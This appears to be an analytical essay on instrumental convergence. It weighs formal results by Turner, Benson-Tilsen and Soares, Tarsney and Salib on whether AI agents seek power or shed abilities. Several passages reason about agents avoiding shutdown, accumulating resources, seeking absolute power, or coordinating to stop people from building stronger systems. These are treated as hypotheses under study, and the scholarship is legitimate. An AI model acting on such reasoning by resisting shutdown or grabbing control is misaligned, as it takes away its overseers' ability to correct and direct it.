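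The disagreement depends on whether an agent cares only about what it gets or also about how it gets it, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a robot will press one of ten buttons on a machine. If it presses one right away, five of the buttons deliver one prize and the other five deliver a second prize. If it improves the machine first, each button delivers a different new prize. A robot that cares only about the prize, with random values for all twelve, has a 10 in 12 chance of preferring one that requires the improvement. But Gallow also allows the robot to care about how it gets the prize, with an independent random value for each combination of prize and way of getting it. There are then ten possible histories with the improvement and ten without it, so the robot is equally likely to choose either.

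The reader's objection therefore holds if the agent values similar outcomes similarly. Other readers of the draft questioned Gallow's independence assumption for this reason, and the assumption seems unrealistic for agents with recognizable goals. Someone who wants milk, for example, normally doesn't care which button produced it. For such goals, counting whole plans supports the thesis more than Gallow's results suggest.

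The agent also needs enough time to benefit from the improvement. Suppose the milk robot takes 20 minutes per trip and could spend 30 minutes on an upgrade that halves the trip time. For a single delivery, the upgrade would make the milk late. If the robot's goal is to minimize its total time over many trips, the upgrade breaks even after three. A million-step problem leaves plenty of time to benefit, so it is a favorable case for the thesis.

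### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. A small decision tree can illustrate two of their results. Suppose a robot must decide whether to keep a routine in its memory:

- Keep the routine, then choose between permanent end states A and B.
- Delete the routine and end up in permanent end state C.

The first result comes from *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021) by Turner and colleagues, whose theorems Thorstad explains. The paper rearranges a goal's values among the states in every possible way and counts how many of the resulting goals favor each choice. Suppose the three end states are worth 1, 2 and 3 per step in some order, which gives six possible orders. To reach the best end state, the agent must keep the routine in four of them and delete it in the other two, so most of the goals favor keeping it.

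In general, suppose the paths available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabeled. Then at least as many of the rearranged goals favor the first choice as the second, provided the agent can't reach either group of states in some other way. This holds for any discount factor γ. Turner and colleagues define the power of being in state s as:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

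R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could get from s onward, including R(s). E is the average over the goals the agent might have. If all six orders are equally likely, the robot's power is about 2.67 after keeping the routine and 2 after deleting it. Power here means only the robot's ability to reach states it values, so it need not involve control over people.

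The count can also favor deletion. Suppose the freed memory lets the robot run new programs that lead to end states D and E, so it can choose among C, D and E after deleting the routine. Three of the five end states then require deletion, so if all five have different values, 60% of the arrangements favor deleting the routine. The theorem favors whichever choice leaves more options, and that choice may be to remove one of the agent's own parts.

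Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, start with a particular goal instead of counting possible ones. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. Its resources determine which actions it can take. They prove that every best plan takes resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if taking them doesn't permanently use up other resources and having them lets the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

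The result extends to the robot if we treat the memory that holds the routine as a region. Suppose the robot cares only about chess and can win at most 60 games in 100 if it keeps the routine. If it uses the freed memory for chess, it can reach end state D and win 70. Provided the robot doesn't need the routine for anything else, every best plan deletes the routine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also cover an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If keeping the routine were worth at most 5 wins to the robot, it would still delete the routine to gain 10.

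"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" discusses outside resources, such as sunlight and living matter, and acknowledges that its model handles "intelligence enhancement" only crudely because the agent is separate from its environment. Extending the model to an agent's own memory is therefore speculative. But the same reasoning that leads an agent to acquire resources can also lead it to take apart one of its abilities for the sake of something it values more. In one of the paper's examples, an agent destroys a useful bit of information in one region to get energy for setting a bit in a region it values more.

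The model assumes that the agent can find the best plan, so it doesn't account for error. It also assumes that resources only add to the available actions, so they are never harmful. This leaves out upkeep and the reactions of other agents, two of the main reasons to shrink.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics of Turner and colleagues' theorems but argues that they don't support the fourth step. An agent might avoid shutdown in order to help people or save whales, and power in Turner and colleagues' sense would help it do that too. More argument is needed to show that keeping its options open would lead it to disempower humanity. Gallow adds that a world without people might give an agent fewer choices, since other decision-makers tend to create them.

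Counting states can also give strange results. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents would tend to enter it, so designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. If one answers that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown also loses its support.

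The same problem arises with abilities. A robot that can greet visitors in 200 slightly different ways has more possible futures than one with a single greeting and a strong chess program, but few agents would give up the chess program to keep the greetings.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem counts goals the agent could have had, while the agent acts on the goal it does have. A person who could help an old woman across the street or rob her might in principle have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of rearranged goals that favor a crime, but it doesn't make the person much more likely to commit one. Training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others.

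This objection to using the theorems is strong when an agent's training objective is known. The MnasNet search chose faster, slightly less accurate networks because its reward penalized latency, and a count of all possible rewards wouldn't have predicted that. The objection is weaker when training leaves an agent's goal uncertain. Thorstad thinks language models' moral understanding makes extreme failures less likely, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do if it had the means.

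### When power can rank an agent's choices

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. The agent's utility function is drawn at random, and swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives a function that is equally likely to be drawn. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

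Suppose one choice leaves an agent with every lottery that another choice would, plus at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to make the first choice. If that choice expands the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent will make it with probability 1. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect, since it can help with many different goals.

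These results support cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal when the agent gives up nothing to get it. As in Good's theorem, an agent that learns more, or gets better at using what it knows, can still act as before, so its set of available lotteries never shrinks. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually involve tradeoffs, in which case neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's.

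Shedding normally involves this kind of tradeoff. A robot that deletes its checkers routine to play better chess gains some lotteries and loses others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every such pair of choices and still predict what random agents will do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers:

- It can rule out one outcome and give the other three a probability of 1/3 each.
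- It can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the last at 0 gets 1 from the first power and 5/6 from the second, so it prefers the first, which avoids the worst outcome. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so it prefers the second, which gives it a better chance of the best outcome. An observer who doesn't know the agents' goals can't rank the two powers in a way that predicts both choices.

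The thesis is more informative when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximizes expected utility, no position is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose an agent would get a utility of 1 from absolute power, 0 from a failed attempt and 0.5 from not trying. It should try if its chance of success is above 50%. If it could get 0.95 without trying, its chance of success would need to be above 95%.

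An agent with a realistic path to near-absolute power might still give up abilities, but it would have a strong reason to choose losses that improve its chances of gaining that power. An agent with many rivals of similar strength has less to gain from seeking power and more to lose. Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis may reveal little about how such an agent behaves.

An agent can also have power over outcomes without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power is more likely to reduce another's. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that the argument for catastrophe succeeds as a whole.

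### Refusing to build a more capable successor

An agent may also decline to improve itself because it doesn't trust the result. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that if people have trouble giving a more capable system the goals they want, an AI may have the same trouble with its successor.

An AI that copies its goal into a stronger successor may still end up in conflict with it. Suppose an AI gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, and it builds a stronger AI with the same rule. The two then compete for metal. Even if one shared score rewards both, they may learn different goals from it. In Salib's example, the first AI was rewarded for making paperclips and came to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. Its successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI regards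 it as a failure. The same could happen if the first AI retrained itself.

Salib argues that recognizing this danger is easier than improving an AI, and that aligning the improved AI is harder than either. If so, an AI that can improve itself will usually see the danger before it can prevent it. Salib therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would prefer to pause self-improvement until they had solved the alignment problem, and might even coordinate to stop people from building stronger systems.

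Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with economic models in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Salib, Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower models that specialize in accumulating power, and that it can't solve the alignment problem. The first assumption excludes upgrades such as a faster processor, so the result doesn't apply to an agent that can make them.

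Salib's argument is also weaker for upgrades that probably won't change the agent's goals. Suppose a chess robot wins 60 games in 100. After retraining, it would win 90 if it kept its goal and none if it didn't, so it should retrain only if the chance of keeping its goal is above two-thirds. With a faster processor, it would win only 65 if it kept its goal, but the chance of that is 99%. It would average about 64 wins, so it should accept the upgrade.

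Salib calls faster hardware a limited and relatively low-risk form of self-improvement, but warns that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. Many changes to a scaffold are smaller still, such as the file-editing tools that the coding agent SICA wrote for itself. Not all scaffold changes are safe for an agent's goals, since stored memories have changed how agents behave. But an agent that refuses to retrain can still become more capable by adding tools, hardware or information.

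A very large potential gain can also outweigh the danger. If a successor could achieve 100 times as much of an unbounded goal as the agent could, and failure meant achieving none of it, the agent should accept any chance of success above 1%. Bostrom's special case, in which an agent could become the first superintelligence, may involve stakes of this size. Salib's argument is most persuasive when the gain is moderate and the agent has a lot to lose.

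The argument also depends on agents having a reason to preserve their goals. Gallow's results support this in simple cases, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent could build a successor with different goals without being irrational.

None of this gives an agent a reason to shrink, since distilling itself into a smaller model would also risk changing its goals. A weak successor is less dangerous to an agent that can still switch it off, but an agent that has deleted its original weights would be unable to do that.

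### Dropping parts while gaining power

Defenders of the thesis can accept that agents shed abilities and still expect them to become more powerful, because an agent can use the resources it frees for something more useful. Suppose an agent that answers 95% of questions correctly replaces itself with ten smaller copies that together use the same hardware. Each copy works as fast as the original but answers only 85% correctly. Together they give about nine times as many correct answers, which is a large gain if the goal is to answer as many questions as possible.

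An agent can also delegate. In the cost model, an agent with high demand for its work earned 95 per period and paid 15 to run its own capacity. Suppose an outside expert would do the same work for 5 but fail 5% of the time, losing all that period's earnings. The average loss from failures would be 4.75, so delegating would cost 9.75 in total. The agent should prefer the expert unless it expects the expert to fail more than about 10.5% of the time.

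The agent has then lost an ability, but it can still get nearly the same results. It now needs a way to keep the expert available and honest. If the expert has goals of its own, Salib's worry about successors applies to the expert too. An agent that relies on others may therefore seek more control over them, or keep enough skill to check their work.

Backups reduce the risk further. Bostrom lists backup systems among the things a superintelligent agent could build with extra resources. An agent might shrink its running part while acquiring more storage for archived skills. Someone who observed only the running part would see a smaller system, even though the agent had permanently lost little.

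Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips shows why a modest goal may not limit this growth. Suppose it is 99% sure it has succeeded, and each further check corrects nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes. The checks raise its chance of success to 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on. The third check adds only 0.009 percentage points, but the agent still prefers it to doing nothing. It therefore has a reason to acquire more resources for checking.

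If each check reduced something else the agent valued by the equivalent of 0.05 percentage points, the agent would stop after two checks. Using energy doesn't have this effect by itself, because the agent may have no other use for the energy once it has made its paperclips. Its goal would have to penalize energy use, or the checks would have to interfere with something else it wants.

A goal limited to one place may not stop an agent from expanding either. Bostrom argues that an agent that cares only about its home planet could still use distant resources to protect the planet and to calculate how to use it better. He adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to collect and use resources, or that compete with equally powerful agents.

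This defense works best against cases of shedding, because the agent chooses the loss and can use the resources it frees. Erosion may free none, and when learned skills pushed out older ones or networks forgot earlier tasks, abilities often disappeared without any compensating gain. An agent that frees resources through an error might be too damaged to use them well. The defense also assumes that the agent knows when to call an expert or restore a backup, an ability it could lose along with the others.

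### When shrinking is a real exception

When an informed agent chooses to become less able overall and doesn't use the freed resources to improve its abilities elsewhere, it is a real exception to the expectation that agents will enhance their cognition. Shrinking is also an exception to power-seeking if the agent ends up with less influence over outcomes. Such shrinking can be rational, depending on the agent's goals and the drawbacks of keeping its abilities.

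The clearest case is a goal that penalizes any resource use by the agent, however small. Suppose a system that controls a building's temperature gains points for comfort and loses points for every unit of computing power it uses. If the building comes to need less control, the system should shrink until using one more unit would gain as many points as it loses. It has no reason to use the freed computing power for something else, because leaving it unused is part of the goal.

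If the penalty applied only above a limit, the system might instead use everything up to that limit for better predictions or backups, even if they improved comfort only slightly. Similarly, if an agent's resource use matters only because it leaves less for its other projects, the agent will move whatever it frees up to those projects. Whether an agent shrinks overall to reduce its resource use therefore depends on whether it values that reduction for its own sake.

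Whether an agent seeks power also depends on whose energy use the penalty covers. An agent that wants to minimize its own energy use has a reason to shrink, but one that wants to minimize everyone's might first seek enough power to switch off other people's machines. Even the first agent might want protection from anyone who could force it to use more energy, though it would have to weigh this against the energy the protection required.

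Other agents can create a different kind of exception, because giving up an ability can influence what they do. In Chicken, a driver who visibly removes the steering wheel loses the ability to steer but gains influence over the other driver, and Tarsney's measure may not be able to rank the driver's positions before and after. If the lost ability is cognitive, this is an exception to cognitive enhancement as a convergent instrumental goal, but it can still be a way of seeking power.

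A goal can favor ignorance or incapacity directly, as in Bostrom's exceptions. More ordinary goals lead an agent to remove an ability only if the ability keeps using resources, the agent is unlikely to need it again, and switching it off or archiving it would free much less. A short deadline isn't enough, since an agent with one delivery left has no reason to delete a skill that uses no resources.

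Systems that do a fixed job for paying users could easily meet these conditions, because users care about speed and price as well as accuracy. SICA's score, for example, penalized cost and time, although SICA still improved mainly by adding tools. The conditions are much harder to meet for the agents that cause the most concern, which have open-ended goals and easy access to more resources. Such an agent can nearly always use the resources it saves, so it is likely to give up abilities only when doing so helps it achieve more elsewhere.
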